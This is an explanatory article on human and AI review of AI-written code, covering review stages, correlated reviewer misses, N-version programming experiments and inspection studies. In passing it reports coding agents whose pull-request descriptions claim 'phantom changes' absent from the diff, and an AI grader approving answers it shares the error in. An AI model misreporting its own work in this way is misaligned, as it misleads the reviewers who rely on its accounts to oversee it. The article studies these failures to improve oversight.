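# Human review of AI-generated code and engineering designs

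## What is reviewed, by whom, and how errors build on one another

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed software change before it enters the team's shared code. The practice grew out of the formal code inspections of the 1970s and 1980s, which had meetings and fixed roles. Most teams now review informally, in writing, through a web tool. Other branches of engineering use a similar independent check, in which someone who did not produce the design, often from a separate team or firm, verifies it.

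AI tools now write much of the code. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents (AI systems that plan, edit and run code over many steps) that submit large numbers of changes. Teams merge many of these with minimal human review, yet people remain accountable for what they merge. How well review protects them depends on where an error enters and what the reviewer happens to know.

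### From request to release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual path of a change on GitHub, a platform where teams store code and coordinate work on it. Developers first describe the task in an issue, an entry in a shared tracker, and discuss it until they agree on what to build. The issue often serves as the specification against which others can later check the work. If it is wrong, only people who know what the work is for are likely to notice, because most later checks compare the code with the issue or with other code. Reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) had less background to gather for the review when they had helped write the issue or had planned the change with its author.

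In the next stage, generation, a developer or an agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and groups related edits into a commit, which the team can later reverse. Editing software flags malformed code immediately. A developer who watches the work can also stop a wrong approach before it spreads to many files.

Automated tests then run the code and compare its results with expected ones. They catch crashes and changes that break behaviour an older test already covers. They cannot catch errors in the expected results, which an AI model now often writes too. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), corrected AI-written test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had inputs that trigger the fault and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. Running tests also carries a security risk, since the automated jobs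 may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub therefore asks for a person's approval before such jobs run on its Copilot agent's work, though administrators can switch that step off (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

The author then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that others can review before it is merged. Reviewers see a description and a diff, which marks the lines that changed. The description can be wrong. Estes and colleagues cite a study of 23,247 agent-written pull requests in which the most common inconsistency was a "phantom change", work that the description claims but that doesn't appear in the diff. Reviewers can find phantom changes by comparing the description with the diff.

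During review, one or more people, and increasingly AI reviewers, comment on particular lines, and the author revises the code until someone accepts or rejects the change. This is usually the last time anyone reads the code before users depend on it.

The platform's rules act as a check before a branch is merged into the main code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked Copilot for a pull request does not count, so another reviewer must approve it. Since September 2026, a project can also let Copilot's reviewer submit an approval that counts toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a human's. If a project requires only one approval and turns the option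 on, it no longer guarantees that a second person has read the change.

Finally, the team packages merged code into a numbered release. Errors found after that show up through monitoring, failed deployments or complaints. Others are found between merge and release, which is still too late for review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee recalled an AI-written fix that solved the problem at hand, but the team noticed only after merging it that it would have broken the way nearly everyone views mail.

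### Autocomplete, sync agents and async agents

Demirer and colleagues sort coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which became widely available with GitHub Copilot in June 2022, suggests the next lines as a developer types. Sync agents, which arrived in early 2025, take a written instruction, then edit several files and run tests while the developer watches and approves. Async agents carry out an assigned task alone on a remote machine and return a finished pull request. GitHub launched its own async agent in May 2025. The boundary between sync and async has since blurred, because tools such as Claude Code and Codex can run either way. In practice, the modes differ in the size of the task and how closely someone supervises it.

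How much of the code anyone has read before review depends on how the developer used AI. With autocomplete, the developer has at least accepted each suggestion. A developer who supervises an agent has seen the work take shape, perhaps only in outline. When an agent has worked alone, the reviewer may be the first person to read any of the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said they now encounter authors who cannot explain or justify a change more often, while 26% said they encounter them less often.

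Demirer and colleagues model how usable output depends on human review. When people must check an agent's work, usable output is min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is the amount the agent generates, *h* is human review effort, and *φ* is the amount of AI output that one unit of that effort can clear. Once *a* exceeds *φh*, generating more code adds no usable output until someone has time to review it. The formula assigns no value to unreviewed work, but in practice teams often merge it anyway, and a shortage of reviewers can then cause defects later instead of delays.

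### What review is for besides finding defects

Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main motive for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. They also spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which most of the defects reviewers found affected how easily people could understand and change the code, not its visible behaviour.

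Newman and colleagues found that 71% of the developers they asked agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More also agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss design with them less in advance, so the pull request may be the first time a second person considers the design.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep a team informed at least as well as human reviewers, for instance by writing explanations on demand. It calls human review of AI code a dead end because people cannot read code as fast as AI generates it. The argument about pace is strong, but the one about knowledge is weaker, because an explanation available on request does not replace a colleague who has read the code and remembers it when something fails.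 The paper's four goals also omit accountability. If a change overcharges customers, a person has to answer for it, and a human reviewer who approved the change shares that responsibility.

Human review is losing some of these benefits too. In the same survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents said reviewing now feels less like mentoring. Respondents split almost evenly on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the codebase.

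### What a reviewer may know or lack

Reviewer context is whatever a reviewer knows or has in view. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, read 900 discussion threads from three open-source projects, each of which began with a reviewer's question, and sorted the questions into seven needs. Most often reviewers wanted to know whether an alternative solution would work. Next came whether they had understood the change correctly, and then why the author had made it. Estes and colleagues add four needs that matter more with agents, among them evidence of testing and whether an AI wrote the code. By where a reviewer would find it, the context falls roughly into these kinds:

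- the change itself, meaning the diff and its description;
- the request behind it, with the reasons and any discussion that settled it;
- the author's reasoning, including approaches the author tried and dropped;
- the surrounding system: what calls the changed code, what its data mean, which other modules depend on it;
- evidence of checking: which tests ran, who wrote them, and whether anyone altered them between runs;
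- history, such as who the author is, what earlier reviewers commented and when the change is due to go live;
- specialist knowledge, of security or tax rules for example, which the reviewer may have or may need to borrow.

Human authors supply much of this in conversation. A developer in an office told Pascarella and colleagues that when a change is unclear, the answer is to ask the colleague who made it. An author's reputation also helps. A reviewer in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) saw that the author had owned the team's test framework for years and concluded that the change would probably come with tests. Neither habit works well with agents. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's code, whoever submitted it.

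Unlike most human authors, an agent leaves a trajectory, which is a log of what it read, changed, ran and abandoned. Estes and colleagues judge that this log directly shows which model and prompt produced a change. They judge that it only partly meets most of reviewers' other needs and does not meet the need for specialist expertise. They have not yet tested whether reviewers make better decisions with it.

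### How an error compounds

A compounding error is a mistake that later work relies on, so it spreads and becomes harder to find and remove. The following example is invented.

A company stores each invoice's balance in a field called `amount_due`, as a whole number of cents, so 12000 means $120.00. An agent is asked to "add a $15 late fee to invoices more than 30 days overdue." It assumes the field holds dollars and writes code that adds 15. It also writes a test that starts with a balance of 120 and checks for 135, and the test passes. In use, a customer who owed $120.00 now owes $120.15, and nobody complains about the fifteen-cent fee. A month later, another agent builds a module for paying in three monthly instalments. It reads the late-fee code to learn what the field means and also assumes dollars, so the module divides 12015 by three and bills the customer $4,005 a month. The correct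 instalment was $45.00, a third of the $135.00 the customer should have owed.

A reviewer who had only the late-fee change would have seen a line that adds 15 to a balance and a test consistent with it, but nothing to show whether 15 means dollars or cents. A reviewer who also had the request would have known that the fee should be fifteen dollars, but could still have missed the error by matching the 15 in the request to the 15 in the code without checking the field's unit. A reviewer who knew the downstream system, perhaps from having built the link to the payment processor, would have known that the field holds cents, and would have noticed both that the fee was fifteen cents and that a test invoice for $1.20 was strange. Adding a second reviewer with only the diff would probably have changed little, since both would tend to miss the same thing.

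By the time the instalment bills go out, fixing the mistake means changing two modules and their tests, correcting the fees on every stored invoice, and issuing refunds. The mistake is also harder to see, because two pieces of code are now consistent with each other.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five AI models had written for benchmark tasks, then had models write tests for them. Tests written in the same session as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or self-checking did not close the gap, and neither the number of tests nor the share of code they ran explained it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about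 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug.

The models that Konstantinou and colleagues used, among them GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind the strongest current ones, so the absolute rates may be out of date. The low figure for fresh sessions is still useful. Starting fresh removes the inherited mistake but does not supply missing knowledge. In the billing case, a new tester given only the request would still not know that the field holds cents.

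Later work can also inherit a poor design that contains no outright error. In the benchmark *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program and then extends its own code to meet a series of new requirements. One task begins with a search tool for Python files and later adds other languages. An agent that ties its first version to Python has to rewrite its code repeatedly. Across the tested agents, all from spring 2026 or earlier, complexity became more concentrated in already complex functions in 77% of runs.

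Engineers tend to be too sure of how much more work it takes to fix an error late. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues did not consistently take more effort to resolve in a later phase. All the projects used the same development method, and the study measured the effort of repair but not the harm to users in the meantime. Still, the result suggests that delay alone does not make errors harder to fix. A misspelt label will take about as much work to fix next year as it does now, while the billing field will take more because other code has come to depend on it.

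### Measures of output and measures of quality

Studies of AI coding tools measure different things, and an increase in one measure does not necessarily lead to an increase in another. The first four measures below cover how much a team produces, and the rest cover the quality of the product.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text that developers or tools add or change | Whether the text was needed; a useful simplification can lower the count |
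| Commits | Recorded bundles of edits | Their size and worth |
| Pull requests | Changes that authors propose or teams merge | Difficulty, and the review effort each one demands |
| Releases | Versions that a team publishes | Whether anyone uses them, and how well they work |
| Defects | Errors that someone found and recorded | Errors that nobody has found yet |
| Security flaws | Weaknesses that scanners, reviewers or attackers found | Unfamiliar kinds of weakness; how much harm each could do |
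| Maintainability | Stand-ins such as duplicated code or very complex functions | Whether the design suits the next change, and whether the team understands it |
| Outages | Failures that interrupt a service | Wrong results from software that keeps running |

Output counts are easy to collect and inflate. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity* points out that counting lines rewards verbosity, counting commits rewards small meaningless ones, and counting merged pull requests rewards trivial ones. The distortion worsens when managers turn a count into a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law, which Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) cites as an objection to such measures. Releases are the output measure closest to a finished product, and AI tools have increased them far less than they have increased lines or commits. Demirer and colleagues track output through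 all these stages but acknowledge that they can infer quality only from signs of consumption such as ratings and downloads.

Maintainability is the hardest aspect of quality to measure because it concerns work that nobody has done yet. Orlanski and colleagues use two proxies. One is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths. The other is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Both can rise while the program still passes its tests.

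Many teams measure failures in service with metrics from DORA, a research programme on software delivery. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, and the rework rate as the share that are unplanned and result from an incident. The invented late-fee change would have added to every output count in the table, but it would not have raised either of these rates until the instalment bills went out, because the software ran without interruption while charging the wrong amount.

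## Why a second reviewer helps and when reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that they catch errors the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, meaning that an error missed by one is no more or less likely to be missed by the other. Together they would miss 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4). A third such reviewer would reduce that to about 6%, and a fourth to under 3%. If misses were always independent, a team could remove nearly every error by adding reviewers.

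Real reviewers tend to overlook the same errors more often than they would if their misses were independent. The mathematics of these correlated misses comes from work on N-version programming, which engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped would make software more reliable. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on the result. The method would work extremely well if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why they generally won't, even when the teams never speak to one another.

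### Errors that differ in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions occur at random, equally often. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so if they were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. Both actually land tails in 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², because the same condition affects both coins even though neither affects the other.

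For programs, the shared condition is the input, since some inputs are hard for almost anyone to handle correctly. For reviewers, it is the error. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the result to methods of finding faults in a single program, which include review. Write *θ*(*i*) for the probability that a reviewer of some kind misses error *i*. Write E for the average over all the errors the work might contain, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Two reviewers of the same kind who work separately both miss error *i* with probability *θ*(*i*)². Averaging over the errors gives

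P(both miss) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The term (E[*θ*])² is the rate at which both reviewers would miss an error if their misses were independent. The variance, Var(*θ*), measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. It is positive unless every error is equally hard to find, which is very unlikely in real work. So two reviewers of the same kind both miss an error more often than their separate miss rates suggest. Reviewers are of the same kind if they find the same errors hard, as may be true of two developers with similar training who read the same diff, or of two runs of one AI model.

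In an invented example, half of the errors in some billing software are coding slips, and half are misunderstandings of how billing works. A programmer who reviews the code misses 10% of the slips and 70% of the misunderstandings, or 40% of all errors. Two such programmers working independently both miss 1% of the slips and 49% of the misunderstandings, or 25% of all errors. If every error were equally likely to be missed, they would both miss only 16% (0.4²). The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the miss rates, since each rate lies 0.3 from the average of 0.4 and 0.3² = 0.09.

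After one programmer's review, seven in eight of the remaining errors are misunderstandings. A second programmer would miss 40% of the errors in unreviewed code, but misses 62.5% of the errors that remain after the first review. A second review that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence that the code is sound than the second programmer's usual record would suggest.

### Reviewers who find different errors hard

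Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. For reviewers A and B, each with their own pattern of difficulty, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = E[*θ*ᴬ*θ*ᴮ] = E[*θ*ᴬ] E[*θ*ᴮ] + Cov(*θ*ᴬ, *θ*ᴮ)

The covariance is positive if the two reviewers tend to find the same errors hard, and negative if the errors that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair catches more errors than independence predicts.

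Suppose a billing specialist reviews the code alongside one programmer. The specialist misses 70% of the slips and 10% of the misunderstandings, so alone the specialist does no better than the programmer. Together they miss 7% of each kind of error (0.1 × 0.7). If their misses were independent, the rate would be 0.16, but the covariance is −0.09, and 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. It would take six programmers to match the 7% rate, since five would still miss about 8%.

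Most real pairs probably fall between these cases. A second programmer who once worked in billing might miss 30% of the slips and 50% of the misunderstandings. That person and the ordinary programmer would both miss 19% of the errors, which is better than two ordinary programmers but worse than if their misses were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, consider this the likely situation for programs written by different methods, and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The 2000 paper gives more reason for hope about finding faults than about writing programs, because a team can aim different checks at different kinds of fault. The team still has to measure the covariance, for instance by recording which reviewer found which error, because it can't be inferred from job titles.

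A reviewer who tends to miss different errors can still add less than a second programmer if that reviewer is much weaker. For example, suppose a specialist notices none of the slips and still misses 60% of the misunderstandings. The specialist's covariance with the programmer is negative, yet the pair misses 26% of the errors, slightly more than two programmers would. According to the 2001 review, the quality of each method also matters when choosing development methods, as well as the difference between them. The review also reports a result by Littlewood and Miller on how to divide a fixed number of attempts among methods. With five attempts and three equally good methods, using them two, two and one times is better than three, one and one, if one success is enough.

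The formulas above assume that a team acts on any error that at least one reviewer flags. A team that runs several AI reviewers may instead act only on what a majority flags, to reduce false alarms. Eckhardt and Lee analysed majority voting and found that where more than half of the versions are likely to fail, adding versions makes a wrong result more likely. In the billing example, three programmers who decide by majority vote miss about 3% of the slips but 78% of the misunderstandings. Overall they miss 41%, which is no better than one programmer alone. If one objection is enough, the same three miss 17%, but the team must investigate every false alarm.

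### Ten steps in a row

The differences grow when work builds on earlier work. Suppose an agent completes a task in ten steps, each relying on the last, and each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error. If reviewers check every step and together miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that no error survives is (1 − 0.02*m*)¹⁰.

| Review of each step | Share of errors missed | Chance that no error survives ten steps |
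|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82% |
| One programmer | 40% | 92% |
| Two programmers | 25% | 95% |
| Two reviewers who miss independently | 16% | 97% |
| A programmer and a billing specialist | 7% | 99% |

Over a hundred steps the gap is much wider: about 61% for two programmers and 87% for the programmer and the specialist.

These figures assume that each step introduces at most one error, that errors arise independently from step to step, and that the mix of slips and misunderstandings stays the same. They also assume that the reviewers do not influence each other. If reviewers relax because a colleague has already approved the change, they will miss more errors together than the formulas predict.

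The calculation also assumes that someone fixes every flagged error correctly without introducing new ones. If one fix in ten fails, the programmer and the specialist achieve about 97% instead of 99%, and the two programmers about 94% instead of 95%. The quality of the fixes limits the result more when reviewers find more of the errors.

The formula would give the same percentages if reviewers checked everything at the end with the same miss rates. The reason to check each step is that errors compound, as with the invoice field that held cents.

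### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The theory does not predict how much failures overlap in practice. Knight and Leveson studied this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program reads simulated radar points, evaluates fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

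Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if failures had been independent, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

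About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined appeared in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. More than one student handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the shared mistakes.

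Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise and not the method itself. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as including requirements for diversity, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams. The critics also thought the program was too small and the testing too limited. In their own study, six teams used six programming languages, and the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

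Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. Programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, so the test has to count coincident failures. The six-language study had not published such a count. They added that the study's specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, that also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, had been in the group that ran the NASA-led study.

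Knight and Leveson have the better case on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently, since their critics produced no data in which they did. The critics also made the broader point that the way teams work affects how much their programs' failures overlap. This is consistent with Littlewood and Miller's formula, and a single classroom experiment could not refute it.

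Duplicated work still improved reliability in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it was useless. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, voting in threes made the students' programs about ten times more reliable on average, though some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. Boeing decided against writing separate versions of the software for its 777 airliner because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. The same trade-off between independence and communication arises when a reviewer has no contact with the author.

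### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. The other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

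Using a different agent helped only a little. Among pairs of failing programs, 65% of those from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different agents. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Other shared failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

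Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the method, but the average overstates the benefit for a typical program because one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for more than half of the 387. Voting removed failures specific to individual programs but not those that programs had in common. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, probably because all or most of its members shared the circle mistake.

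### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They tested many more models, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford benchmark with results for 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

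Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that trend has continued, replacing two weaker reviewers with two stronger ones lowers each one's miss rate but may make their remaining misses more alike.

The study is limited as evidence about review because it measures how often two models give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong, while the joint-miss formulas require how often both are wrong. Tests often include a tempting wrong option, so people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figure, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. The study also used multiple-choice questions, which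 differ from code review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that reviews by different models shared 37–46% of their findings, compared with 52% for repeated reviews by one model, but it did not thereby measure how often reviewers miss the same errors.

When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer itself. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself. An AI reviewer that shares the coding model's misconception will likewise approve the faulty code.

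### Whether different reviewers still need a specification

Even very different reviewers can miss the same errors if none of them knows what the code should do. Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer given only the code can judge whether it is consistent and plausible, but not whether it does what someone wanted. Using a different model makes the reviewers' errors less alike, but a specification is what tells them what the code should do.

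Zietsman favours executable specifications, which are examples in a fixed form ("given a list of ten items, when I request the last page, then…") that a computer can run as tests. Whether they pass does not depend on what any model has learned. Zietsman would put these tests first and use AI review only for problems they cannot express, such as drift from a design that nobody wrote down.

Zietsman tested the idea in three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. In the first, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong page boundary or a faulty leap-year rule. Claude reviewed each function five times without a specification and found the bug every time. This counts against the strong form of the argument, because a reviewer given only the code can also use general knowledge from its training.

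In the second experiment, the functions broke the conventions of particular trades. Zietsman had to rerun it after noticing that comments in the code stated the correct rules, which in effect gave the reviewer a specification. With neutral comments, Claude found three of the bugs in every review and a fourth in four out of five reviews. It never found the fifth, in which a function interpolated interest rates linearly where the bond market uses a logarithmic method.

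The third experiment used four AI reviewers from three model families. One function broke a medical coding rule about which codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and none of the reviewers caught it in twenty reviews. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five of its reviews, but the other three reviewers never did, and Claude's reviews stated the swapped figures as the official rule. Without a specification, using a different reviewer was enough to catch the fuel bug but not the diagnosis bug.

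The executable specifications caught every planted bug, but this is weak evidence because, as Zietsman acknowledges, each specification targeted a bug its author already knew about. In practice, someone has to know the rule the code must follow and think to write it down as a test, and that person could also explain the rule to the reviewer. A test is more reliable than an explanation, though. Zietsman cites work by Jin and Chen in which language models that compared code with written requirements often rejected correct code.

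Some further evidence suggests that what reviewers read can matter more than which model they are. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voted on proposals. The models approved 62.9% of the risky proposals when they all read the same evidence, and 22.9% when they had independent sources of evidence.

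The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Using different reviewers is often enough to catch errors that can be found from the code or general knowledge. For a rule that appears in neither, such as a company's own refund policy, *θ* is close to 1 for every reviewer, so adding reviewers barely reduces the chance that they all miss the error. At least one reviewer needs an outside reference, such as a specification or a colleague who knows the downstream system.

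Reviewers can also miss the same errors because they rely on the same specification. Suppose one in twenty errors is in the specification and every reviewer trusts it. The programmer and the billing specialist from the earlier example would then miss about 12% of all errors instead of 7%, and adding more reviewers who work from the same document could not bring the figure below 5%. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues addressed this problem by preparing two independent specifications in a formal language and checking them against each other mathematically before the next stage of development.

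### Computer-checked proof

Formal verification is the strictest form of checking against an outside reference. Engineers write the specification as a mathematical statement. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program satisfies it for every permitted input, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. For mismatches between the program and the formal specification, *θ* is effectively zero, and a second reviewer looking for them adds nothing.

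People must still judge whether the specification is right. Suppose a function should sort a list of names, but its specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list would provably satisfy it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same names as the input. Likewise, a proof could establish that the late-fee code adds exactly 15 to the stored balance, and the customer would still pay fifteen cents. People must also check the proof's assumptions about everything outside the program, such as what other systems send to it.

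Zietsman treats wrong specifications as the errors no automated pipeline can catch, and lists human remedies such as testing with users and watching how they use the product.

The proof checker handles one kind of error but misses every error in the specification, so the most useful addition is a person who reads the specification and knows what its users need. If a fifth of all errors are in the specification and that person misses 30% of them, the person and the checker together miss 6% of all errors. With a second proof checker instead of the person, they would still miss 20%.

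## Experiments on people reviewing code

Some of the best evidence on how real reviewers behave comes from experiments on formal inspections in the 1990s. Reviewers in an inspection first read the work alone, then met to pool what they had found. People, not AI, wrote all the material, but the experiments are still useful evidence about human reviewers.

### One, two or four reviewers

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covers 88 inspections held over 18 months in a real project at Lucent Technologies to build a compiler for the company's telephone-switch developers. When a piece of code was ready, typically about 300 lines, a researcher randomly chose whether one, two or four people would review it, then drew their names at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams, and in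 some of those cases the code's author had to fix the problems the first team found before the second team began.

Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but four found no more than two. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs did not help either. When the code's author had to fix defects between the two pairs' inspections, the median wait for the final meeting was 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements. The project dropped this method as too slow after only four inspections.

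The result for four reviewers is puzzling. Each member of a team of four found about as much as each member of a pair, and in the typical inspection no defect appeared in more than one person's notes, so the larger team should have brought more defects to the meeting. The lack of overlap does not show that the reviewers had complementary skills, because a typical inspection found only about 12 defects per thousand lines, or fewer than four in a piece of code of average size. Two people who each find one or two of those will seldom find the same ones.

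Porter and colleagues suspect the meeting was part of the reason. Teams of four rejected a larger share of the issues their members had raised, and some of those may have been real defects. Chance could also explain the result, since only 13 inspections had a single team of four and 26 had a single team of two, each on different code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a third or fourth reviewer adds nothing.

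The evidence against using a single reviewer is somewhat stronger, though it comes from only seven inspections. These took place in the project's first months, when inspections generally found more defects, so the timing should have favoured single reviewers. The project stopped using them because they found too few defects.

Only 18% of the issues recorded at meetings were true defects, meaning errors in the program's behaviour. Another 60% were about style or readability, and 22% needed no change. About 30% of the defects first came up in the meeting, when reviewers went through the code together. Earlier studies that Porter and colleagues cite put that share at 5% and 25%, so it is unclear how many defects a team would miss by reviewing only in writing.

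The reviewers had no checklists and no assigned roles, so all four members of a large team looked for the same things. Porter and colleagues concluded that better techniques for finding defects would probably improve inspections more than changing the number of people or sessions.

### Reading as a user, a designer or a tester

Perspective-based reading is one such technique. Each reviewer takes the role of someone who will later depend on the document and drafts what that person would need. The tester writes test cases, the designer sketches a design, and the user writes a manual. Each also answers a set of questions while drafting. One of the tester's questions is whether a test will "yield the correct value in the correct units". Answering that question might have exposed the late-fee error in the invented billing example, where the code treated cents as dollars.

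Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried the technique on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The developers reviewed requirements documents, which state what a program must do, rather than code. Two documents described everyday systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and contained 29 and 27 planted defects. The other two came from NASA flight software and contained 15 planted defects each. On the first day, participants reviewed one document of each kind by their usual method. They then learned one of the three roles and used it to review the other two documents.

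Twelve people took part in a 1994 pilot, and 14 others in a revised version in 1995. Each person worked alone, and the researchers then simulated every possible team of three by pooling individual findings, with one reader per role in the teams that used the technique. The percentages below are average shares of the planted defects found.

| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, assigned role | Three readers pooled, usual method | Three readers pooled, one per role |
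|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA software | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, everyday systems | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA software | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

The gains for pooled teams were statistically significant in both 1995 comparisons. For single readers, only the gain on everyday systems in 1995 was.

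The averages suggest that roles helped mainly because each reader found more defects. The technique's intended benefit, that different roles lead readers to different defects, as in the theory of complementary reviewers, appears to have been smaller. In the 1995 result for everyday systems, readers without roles each found 24.6% of defects on average. Three such readers would together find about 57% if their misses were independent. The pooled teams found 48%, so their misses overlapped. With roles, the same calculation gives about 69%, and the teams found 62%. Roughly 11 or 12 points of the 14-point improvement therefore came from each reader finding more, and only two or three from less overlap. This is a rough calculation from averages, but the overlap was also somewhat smaller with roles in the other three rows.

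In the 1995 run, the readers who took the designer's role on the cash-machine document together found 11 defects. Readers in the tester and user roles found all but two of these. The defects found by the different roles overlapped even more on the NASA documents.

The experiment had no control group, and the roles always came on the second day, so practice may account for some of the improvement. It also assigned the 1995 roles at random, so it tested whether telling people to read like a tester helps, rather than whether a tester's knowledge does.

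Some participants did not keep to their roles. Experienced people were more likely to return to their old method, and one said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Years of experience in a role had little relation to how many defects a person found when using it.

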